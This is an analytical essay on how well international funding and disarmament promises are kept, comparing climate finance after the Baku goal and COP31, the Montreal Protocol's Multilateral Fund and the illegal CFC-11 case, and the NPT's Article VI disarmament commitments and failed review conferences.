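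The UN Environment Programme found that public adaptation finance from developed countries fell from $27.9 billion in 2022 to $25.9 billion in 2023, according to Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation*. The OECD, which includes private money, counted $33.6 billion for 2023. Even with a fixed baseline and a narrow definition, the two bodies could reach different verdicts on whether donors kept their promise.

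### The aim of tripling it by 2035

The least developed countries went to the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, proposing that donors triple adaptation finance to at least $120 billion a year by 2030, all of it in grants. *Why COP30’s ‘tripling adaptation finance’ target is less ambitious than it seems* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes how negotiators loosened the proposal. They moved the date to 2035 and removed a reference to 2025 as the baseline year. They also placed the aim "in the context of" the Baku goal, which allowed loans, private investment and voluntary contributions from developing countries to count towards it.

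Without a baseline, "triple" has no definite value. Three times the 2019 figure is $56 billion, three times the 2024 figure is $104 billion, and three times the rounded Glasgow target is $120 billion. Gaia Larsen of the World Resources Institute (WRI), a Washington research organisation, told Gabbatiss that a reference to Glasgow in the text points to $120 billion. That reading is reasonable, but a donor could dispute it. Lina Yassin, an adviser to the least developed countries, said they had wanted "a clear number, tied to a clear baseline year".

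Even $120 billion would require less from donors than it seems, since WRI estimates that more than a quarter of it could come from sources that the Glasgow promise excluded. It would also cover only part of the $310 billion a year that the UN Environment Programme estimates developing countries will need by 2035.

Developing countries tried to settle the question at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. They asked for a baseline and a yearly path, arguing that they could not plan around a goal without them. Hong (2026) reported this in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia. Developed countries proposed having no text on adaptation finance. The $120 billion figure appeared in the talks on an overall agreement, but the drafters later dropped it, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance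 pledge*.

### The American withdrawal and cuts to aid

The United States joined the Baku agreement under President Biden and then withdrew from international climate efforts under President Trump. In 2025 it cancelled all its remaining pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN climate funds, after paying in $2 billion. It also used its position as a major shareholder in the World Bank to press the bank to drop its target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with climate benefits. The bank, which is the largest single provider of climate finance to developing countries, dropped the target in June 2026.

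Other shareholders limited the damage at the bank. More than 100 developing countries circulated a letter defending its climate plan, and with support from developed countries they kept it in place. The bank's main lending arms also kept their separate climate targets of 30% to 45% of their financing.

Donors pay most of their bilateral climate finance from their foreign aid budgets. According to NRDC's overview, total aid fell by 8.5% in 2024 and by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record. The United States accounted for 70% of the 2025 drop. Forecasters expect a further 6.9% fall in 2026, which would leave aid about a third lower than in 2023. Many donors have tried to protect climate spending within their smaller aid budgets, so climate finance may not fall by as much.

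Public climate finance fell by 2.6% in 2024, before the largest aid cuts. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's report, told AFP that the drop in bilateral finance partly reflected a return to normal after a sharp rise in 2023 (Free Malaysia Today, *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*, 2026). The drop is therefore weak evidence of a lasting decline.

Even a signed pledge can give little protection against cuts. In May 2026 the United Kingdom told the Green Climate Fund that it would pay only half of the £1.6 billion it had pledged in 2023. It had signed for the pledge and the fund had budgeted for the money, so the cut disrupted the fund's plans. By contrast, the United States had never signed agreements to make its full pledge official, so the fund had not counted on that money.

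### The fall in multi-year pledges

Donors have announced their climate spending several years in advance, first for 2015–2020 and then for 2021–2025. Each government names its own figure in these pledges, which makes them the closest the collective goals have come to national shares. Nearly all of the second round expired in 2025.

Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, an analysis for Carbon Brief, compared developed countries' current pledges of public finance with their previous ones. The previous pledges came to about $42 billion a year. The current ones average $11.8 billion a year for the rest of the decade, a fall of about 71%. Only five countries had announced new multi-year pledges, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had announced none, and nobody expected one from the United States.

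These amounts are in US dollars, although the article prints some of them in pounds. They come from a tracker kept by NRDC and the climate think tank E3G, which convert every pledge into dollars (Hartzell, *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker*). The article's 2024 figure for bilateral finance, printed as £43.9 billion, also matches the OECD's $43.9 billion.

Pledges can fall by 71% without spending falling as much. Suppose a government pledged $6 billion a year until 2025 and has announced nothing since. It counts as zero in the new total, even if its parliament approves $5 billion for 2026. Most of the recorded fall comes from such missing announcements. The EU and its member states, for instance, provided €32.3 billion in public climate finance in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). Several member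 states may keep spending large sums without a published plan.

Still, past pledges were a fair guide to spending. Bilateral public finance in 2024 was close to the total donors had pledged, although some countries missed their targets and others exceeded them. If bilateral finance kept its 2024 share of the total, donors would have to provide about $96 billion of the $300 billion in 2035, eight times what they have now pledged. The lack of pledges also does harm, because a government planning a ten-year irrigation scheme needs to know what money is coming.

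Experts told Gabbatiss that wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right had made new pledges harder. NRDC said that governments used to announce pledges at summits but now bury them in policy documents, perhaps because they see the pledges as a liability at home. In mid-2026 NRDC counted seven countries with new pledges since 2024 and described all the pledges as increases. That seems to conflict with an earlier Carbon Brief analysis, which found that the United Kingdom was halving its climate finance.

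### What the Antalya conference decided

The Antalya conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Its main result on finance was a programme of further talks. Parties will discuss the delivery of climate finance at the 2027 and 2028 conferences, with workshops, written submissions and a yearly report by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Ministers will also hold a round table on how countries are carrying out the Baku goal. In *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, written for the Third World Network, Palmuu (2026) described the decision as a win for developing countries, since developed countries had at first resisted negotiating any text.

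The dispute behind the programme is over which countries must provide climate finance, and how much. Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide it, while Article 9.2 encourages other countries to do so voluntarily. Developing countries wanted the talks to focus on the duty in Article 9.1. Developed countries wanted to discuss Article 9 as a whole, including new contributors, and Switzerland proposed separate work on widening the group of donors. The compromise mentions Article 9.1 "in the context of" the whole article. At the request of developed countries, the parties also agreed that the talks should be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive", so they are unlikely to use them to assign national shares.

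The conference failed to adopt its overall political agreement, the Antalya Pact. It was the first yearly conference since 2009 to end without one, according to *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service. The two sides disagree about who was to blame.

The EU said the draft was too weak to accept because it did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels that countries had agreed on in 2023. The draft also gave a large role to capturing carbon dioxide, which some saw as a way to keep burning fossil fuels. The parliament's note attributes the omission to Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, and says more than 130 parties refused to adopt the draft. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called the outcome "a step backwards on science and ambition".

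Chatterjee and Kung (2026), also writing for the Third World Network, give the view of many developing countries in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact referred to the transition. Many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite its weak passages on finance, but objected to adding a voluntary plan on fossil fuels that had never had consensus. Some accused the EU of hypocrisy for buying African gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels. Much of this account relies on unnamed sources.

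Chatterjee and Kung also dispute the figure of 130 countries. They list negotiating groups that did not support adding the fossil fuel plan and that together include more than 100 developing countries. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so some must appear in both counts. This is possible because a country can disagree with its own group, and some small island and least developed states did side with the EU. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) likewise lists several climate-vulnerable nations among those that rejected the pact, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. In both accounts, the pact failed because the consensus rule let oil exporters keep fossil fuels out of the text and then let the EU and its allies block what remained.

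Developing countries lost little money directly when the pact collapsed. The draft kept the aim of tripling adaptation finance but no longer gave a figure, and Carbon Brief found no clear reference in it to scaling up climate finance.

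## The Montreal Protocol and its fund for developing countries

Rich countries have kept an older environmental funding promise much better than their promise on climate finance. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every country has joined the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances and that developed countries have paid for much of the work in developing countries.

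### Limits, trade bans and help with compliance

The treaty limits each country's production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) to percentages of its past levels. Developing countries follow the same path as developed ones, but years later. A country qualified for this grace period if it used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) per person a year.

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
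| --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Freeze in 1999, 50% cut by 2005, 85% by 2007, phase-out by 2010 |
| HCFCs, the first substitutes | Phase-out by 2020, with a small allowance for servicing until 2030 | Freeze in 2013, 35% cut by 2020, 67.5% by 2025, 97.5% by 2030, phase-out by 2040 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | 85% cut by 2036 | Freeze in 2024 or 2028, 80% cut by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

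The 1987 text was much weaker, and developed countries only had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992 as the scientific evidence grew. They can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change then binds everyone without new ratification. They have always agreed by consensus, but a reluctant country knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country must ratify the amendment. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 developing countries that receive help under the treaty had ratified the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs in 2016.

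Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import from them products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and export markets, and it lost more of them as more countries joined. Chemical companies also could not escape the limits by moving their factories to such a country.

Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. If the figures exceed its limit, a committee of ten parties asks for an explanation and a plan, with dates, for returning to compliance. The parties can then offer money or technical help, issue a caution, and finally suspend privileges such as the right to trade as a member or receive funds. In 1995, for example, Russia warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties accepted a later date but restricted its CFC exports,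 and donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000.

### How the Multilateral Fund raises and spends money

China and India, whose use of CFCs was growing, at first stayed out of the treaty and asked for help with its costs. The parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within two years.

Each developed country owes the fund a set share of an agreed total, known as its assessed contribution. The shares follow the UN's budget scale, and no country pays more than 22%, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Every three years, TEAP estimates how much money developing countries will need to meet their next limits, and the parties then negotiate the total.

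The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra costs a country incurs because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on a CFC-free production line, and $500,000 of that buys additional capacity. The incremental cost is $1.5 million. If a company from a developed country owns a fifth of the factory, the fund leaves out that fifth and pays $1.2 million. The fund can also pay for patents, training and scrapping equipment early. Because it gives grants for specific costs, it avoids most of the disputes over loans and "new and additional" money that complicate climate finance.

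The fund pays recipients in instalments under multi-year agreements, and it also pays for independent checks of their consumption. In HCFC plans, it must hold back at least 10% of the money for refrigerator servicing until the plan's last year. The fund also pays for a national ozone unit in each country, a small government office that runs the programme and gives the treaty a permanent advocate during implementation, when many promises fail.

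A board of 14 members approves the spending. Developed and developing countries hold seven seats each, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set the terms or approve spending alone. The board usually decides by consensus.

By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion in total, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The board had approved $4.49 billion of spending, or 87% of the pledges, and $3.90 billion had reached projects. The board can approve only what the fund holds, so approvals roughly indicate how much donors have paid. A little of that money came from interest, but the fund also held several hundred million dollars that it had not yet spent. Donors had therefore probably paid about nine-tenths of what they owed, or more.

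Even so, the latest funding round was poor. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. TEAP had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Every round from 1994 to 2026 had raised between $400 million and $526 million in new money, so the new contributions are the lowest since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. TEAP's estimate may be somewhat high, because it assumes that all 19 remaining countries will ratify the Kigali Amendment by 2029. The large sum left over also suggests the fund had been spending more slowly than planned. But even the low end of TEAP's estimate exceeds the agreed budget by more than $500 million.

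### Results for the chemicals and the ozone layer

Developing countries have ended their permitted use of CFCs, halons and several other groups of chemicals, apart from small exemptions. The Multilateral Fund credits its projects with eliminating 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. Total approved funding comes to less than $9,000 per weighted tonne.

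The early record on HFCs is also good. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that almost all parties met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2022 edition of the official scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's summary, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's project page, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

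The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of how well the treaty works, because weather also affects it. The 2026 hole over Antarctica was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That estimate understates the treaty's effect, because without the treaty the chemicals would probably have kept accumulating after 2000. In 2009 Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

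Some of the remaining damage comes from chemicals that the treaty permits, so it reflects an ambition gap rather than an implementation gap. The treaty's limits exclude ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of this feedstock would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

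### The illegal production of CFC-11

The worst known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. All countries should have stopped producing it by 2010, and they reported almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some of the gas, but those leaks should have been declining.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions had in fact risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, or roughly a quarter. The team calculated this from measurements of the air:

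emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total fell by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, about 70,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air. Montzka's team found that the decline had slowed by half, and that leaks from old equipment could not plausibly explain the slowdown. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the new gas was coming from eastern Asia.

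Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then visited or telephoned foam makers in China, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had also recorded spikes of the gas, and in 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used weather models to trace them to their source. They concluded that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because monitoring stations cover only part of the world.

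China's government inspected foam factories, shut down illegal production and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase, and eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall. The other parties pressed China for information but did not suspend any of its privileges. We can't tell how much of China's response was due to the treaty and how much to embarrassment or to domestic policy on pollution.

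The illegal emissions were small compared with those of the late 1980s, when the world released about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. But they continued for about six years before anyone reported them. The treaty's own reporting system did not reveal them. Scientists discovered them by measuring the air independently of what governments declared.

The parties have been slow to extend that monitoring. In 2025 they chose ten possible sites for new stations, but at their 2026 meeting they could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. The existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The air also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. In 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

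### Whether the problem was easy

Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because ozone was an unusually easy problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the benefits far exceeded the costs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used these figures to explain why the United States supported this treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

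This explains much of American behaviour but less of other countries'. China and India had poorer populations, growing demand for refrigerators and more urgent uses for their money. They joined after the parties offered to pay. Self-interest also did not prevent the illegal use of CFC-11, because foam makers saved money by using it while the whole world bore the harm.

Substitutes became available partly because of regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when it saw no market for them, and expanded it again as international limits became likely. Some uses still have no good substitute. Aircraft, for example, still carry halon 1301 to put out fires.

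Ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers but a great many users. The fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, many of them for small workshops and repair technicians. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, which involves most of the world's energy supply. But the treaty also made ozone depletion easier to solve by creating a market for substitutes and paying poorer countries to switch.

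### The comparison with climate finance

Unlike climate finance, the fund assigns shares to its contributors, but it is also far smaller. Either difference could help explain its better payment record. The new contributions for 2027–2029 average $120 million a year, less than a thousandth of the climate finance reported for 2024. A country paying the maximum share of 22% owes about $26 million a year, while ODI put the fair American share of the climate goal at $44.7 billion. A finance minister can find $26 million without a political fight. The fund's record therefore shows that most rich countries will pay assigned shares of a small bill, but it provides little evidence that they would do so for a very large one.

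Assigned shares also don't guarantee enough money in total. They determine what each donor owes after the parties agree on a budget, but donors can still keep that budget low, as they did in 2026.

Donors also had more to gain from the ozone fund than from much climate finance. Every tonne of CFCs that a factory in India stopped using helped protect people in Europe and North America from ultraviolet light. Paying for cleaner power abroad benefits donors in a similar way, but a sea wall in Bangladesh mostly protects Bangladeshis. Governments might therefore be slower to pay into an adaptation fund, even one with the same rules as the ozone fund.

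## The disarmament promises of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets precise duties only for countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the Montreal Protocol gives every country limits to meet by set dates. The NPT has 191 parties. Five are nuclear-weapon states, a status open only to countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Four more countries have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

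In Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to stop the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The parties must also seek a wider treaty under which all countries would disarm completely, with international checks. The words "at an early date" apply only to the arms race, and the article sets no deadline or list of steps for disarmament.

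### Why Article VI has no deadline

In the 1960s India, Sweden and other countries wanted a treaty that tied the ban on new nuclear powers to specific steps by the existing ones, such as a test ban and arms cuts. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes how the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom refused, arguing that such conditions would make a treaty impossible. Sweden gave way, while India rejected the treaty. The phrase about negotiating in good faith came from Mexico, whose ambassador called the result an "imperfect obligation".

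Most countries accepted the weak wording because the treaty made them safer even without disarmament. A country that feared its neighbours might build nuclear weapons gained a lot if they all promised not to. But signing also meant accepting a lower status than five other states, which was hard to defend at home. The negotiators therefore gave the non-nuclear states two ways to put pressure on those five. The parties could review the treaty every five years, and it would expire after 25 years unless they extended it.

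In 1995 the parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, without a vote. The non-nuclear states gave up the threat of letting the treaty lapse in return for new disarmament promises that were politically but not legally binding. Many of them wanted a permanent treaty for their own security, which had already weakened their bargaining position.

### Two readings of the duty to negotiate

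In a 1996 advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found in Article VI a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". On this reading, the parties must both negotiate sincerely and achieve nuclear disarmament. The judges supported this conclusion unanimously, according to the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

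Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and official, rejects the Court's reading. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he argues that the article requires only negotiation in good faith. He reasons that the drafters wrote firm duties elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have written "shall conclude" if they had meant it. A state can also negotiate honestly and fail, perhaps because others refuse to cooperate. Ford adds that the negotiators considered and rejected binding disarmament steps, that advisory opinions do not bind states, and that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI.

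In 2002 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Court's conclusion by 161 votes to 4, according to Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*. In a 2026 talk published by PNND, a network of legislators, the lawyer John Burroughs pointed out that the Court also relied on General Assembly resolutions, including a unanimous one from 1954. The duty may therefore not depend on the wording of the NPT alone.

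Ford has the stronger case on the text and the drafting history. The Court's reading fits better with the purpose of the exchange, since few states would have renounced nuclear weapons in return for endless talks. In practice the two readings differ little. Even on the Court's reading, the duty to conclude negotiations has no deadline and no state can conclude them alone, so a critic would still have to examine how hard a particular state had tried to show that it was in breach.

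Even then, people disagree about which talks count. In a debate at the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a Washington think tank, the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued that past arms control negotiations were not disarmament negotiations, and concluded that the nuclear-weapon states were in breach of Article VI. Ford, the other speaker, disagreed.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases over nuclear disarmament against nine states at the International Court of Justice, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so the cases against the other six could not go ahead without those states' consent.

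In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against the United Kingdom by eight votes to eight, with its president casting the deciding vote. The Court held in *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its claim. A Marshallese delegate had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal obligations. But the United Kingdom was not at that conference and the delegate had not mentioned it by name, so the Court did not accept that the British government must have known of the accusation. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reported that the Court dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan on similar grounds, by nine votes to seven.

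A country could avoid this problem by sending a clear written complaint before suing. But in 2017 the United Kingdom changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, which now exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent. The Court has never ruled on whether any state has broken Article VI.

### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

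Since Article VI lists no steps, the parties agreed on some at later conferences. The 1995 decision to extend the treaty came with principles that called for a test ban treaty by 1996 and a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. In 2000 the parties adopted thirteen "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. In 2010 they agreed on a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament.

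| Year | Promise | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Complete a test ban treaty by 1996 | States adopted the treaty on time, but it is not in force |
| 1995, 2000, 2010 | Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons (the 2000 text aimed to finish within five years) | No substantive negotiations |
| 2000 | Eliminate nuclear arsenals, with no date | All five states still have theirs |
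| 2010 | Bring New START, a US–Russian arms treaty, into force | Done in 2011, but the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| 2010 | Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The organisers postponed it and set no new date |
| 2010 | Nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress in 2014 | All five reported, but with few new facts |

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign, monitored the 2010 plan for five years. In its final assessment, Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015), in *The NPT Action Plan*, rated every action:

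| Part of the plan | Actions | Definite progress | Limited progress | No progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

(The assessment's text mentions 23 non-proliferation actions, but its ratings add up to 24.)

The campaigners want to abolish nuclear weapons and may have marked the nuclear-weapon states harshly. But *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan* (Mukhatzhanova, 2013), a separate study for an American research centre, also found that progress on the disarmament actions was "very limited". The campaigners' ratings were also sometimes generous. One action encouraged states to close or convert plants that made nuclear material for weapons. The campaigners counted it as progress because most of these plants had already closed, although states had taken no specific steps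 since 2010. They rated none of the three main actions on cutting arsenals as fully carried out.

The non-proliferation actions were also easier, since most involved carrying on as before. The difference between the two ratings therefore exaggerates how much harder the non-nuclear states tried. Vague wording made the whole plan hard to assess, because a state can claim to have "encouraged" or "facilitated" something without changing anything.

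### The test ban treaty

A ban on nuclear tests makes it harder for a country to develop new types of warhead and for a new nuclear power to be sure that its weapons work. Non-nuclear states wanted a ban as a first step towards disarmament, and the preamble of the NPT mentions it (United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, 2009).

The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, within the deadline set the year before. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India,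 Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

Nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. The five nuclear-weapon states have not openly tested since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The test-ban treaty is only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992, before serious negotiations began, and computer simulations later made tests less necessary for countries with long testing experience. But France and China stopped only in 1996, as the negotiations were ending. The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates provisionally, has also made it very hard to hide a test of any size, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

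The missing ratifications still matter because sensors can miss very small explosions, and the test-ban treaty provides for inspections at suspected test sites only once it is in force. The United States has accused China of a secret test in 2020, and China says it is honouring its moratorium. Without inspections, neither government can prove its case. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, which Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, sees as a danger to the norm against testing.

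### The treaty on material for nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If countries stopped producing it, their existing stocks would limit how many weapons they could build. The NPT parties have promised three times to negotiate a ban on production. In 2000, in a text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they urged that talks begin immediately and aim to finish within five years.

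They assigned the task to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of 65 countries that decides everything by consensus, including its own work programme. Pakistan, a member of the Conference but not a party to the NPT, has blocked the talks for most of the time since 2009. India has more material that it could use for weapons, and Pakistan argues that a ban on new production alone would make this advantage permanent. The NPT parties had therefore made a promise that they could not keep without Pakistan's consent.

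Gandenberger and colleagues also blame the NPT parties for not looking hard enough for another way to start negotiations. The General Assembly can start them by majority vote, and it set up a group of experts from 25 countries to study what a treaty could contain. But India would have little reason to join a ban without Pakistan, and neither China nor Pakistan would want to accept limits that India had refused.

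By 2015 four of the nuclear-weapon states had publicly stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and outside experts believed that China had stopped too. As with testing, governments showed restraint even though the treaty was unfinished. But each can resume production at any time, and there is no agreed way to check whether it has. A ban would also have little direct effect on the United States and Russia, whose stocks of highly enriched uranium exceed their military needs.

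### The failed conferences of 2015 and 2022

The parties normally adopt the final document of a review conference only by consensus. They have held 11 conferences and agreed on a substantive document at four of them, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. Even the 2000 conference nearly failed because the United States and Iraq could not agree on how to mention Iraq's breach of the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute.

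The 2015 conference failed over an earlier broken promise. In 1995 the parties passed a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered greatly to Arab states because Israel has nuclear weapons. When it became clear that a conference on the zone planned for 2012 would not take place, Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest, and its delegation complained that it could not continue to "agree on outcomes that do not get implemented". In 2015 the United States blocked the final document because it included a proposal for a new conference on the zone.

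In 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia alone blocked the document. It objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied.

### The failed conference of 2026

The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities before the 2026 conference met in New York in April and May. The IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), citing diplomats who spoke anonymously, reports that Iran rejected this sentence and also objected when the drafters removed a passage condemning the attacks.

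The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, could have asked the conference to adopt the draft, which would have forced any objectors to speak up. Viet decided not to, so no country formally blocked it. In the eyewitness account *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) notes that only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets, which marked it as unsettled. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept the draft.

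The dispute over Iran was therefore the immediate cause of the failure, but a deal on Iran might not have been enough. Russia had objected to passages on North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant. Viet removed both, which upset South Korea, Japan and several European states. No country had to state its position on the final text, so nobody can be sure whether these disagreements would also have blocked it.

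The nuclear-weapon states had also greatly weakened the text on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. The last draft no longer described disarmament as urgent or criticised the expansion of arsenals. It also dropped references to a successor to New START and to a halt in producing fissile material, as well as the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

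The UN's comparison does not show who asked for these cuts. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, despite their quarrels with each other. Both work for the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a similar account, and Elbahtimy says many non-nuclear states also blamed lobbying by the nuclear-armed ones.

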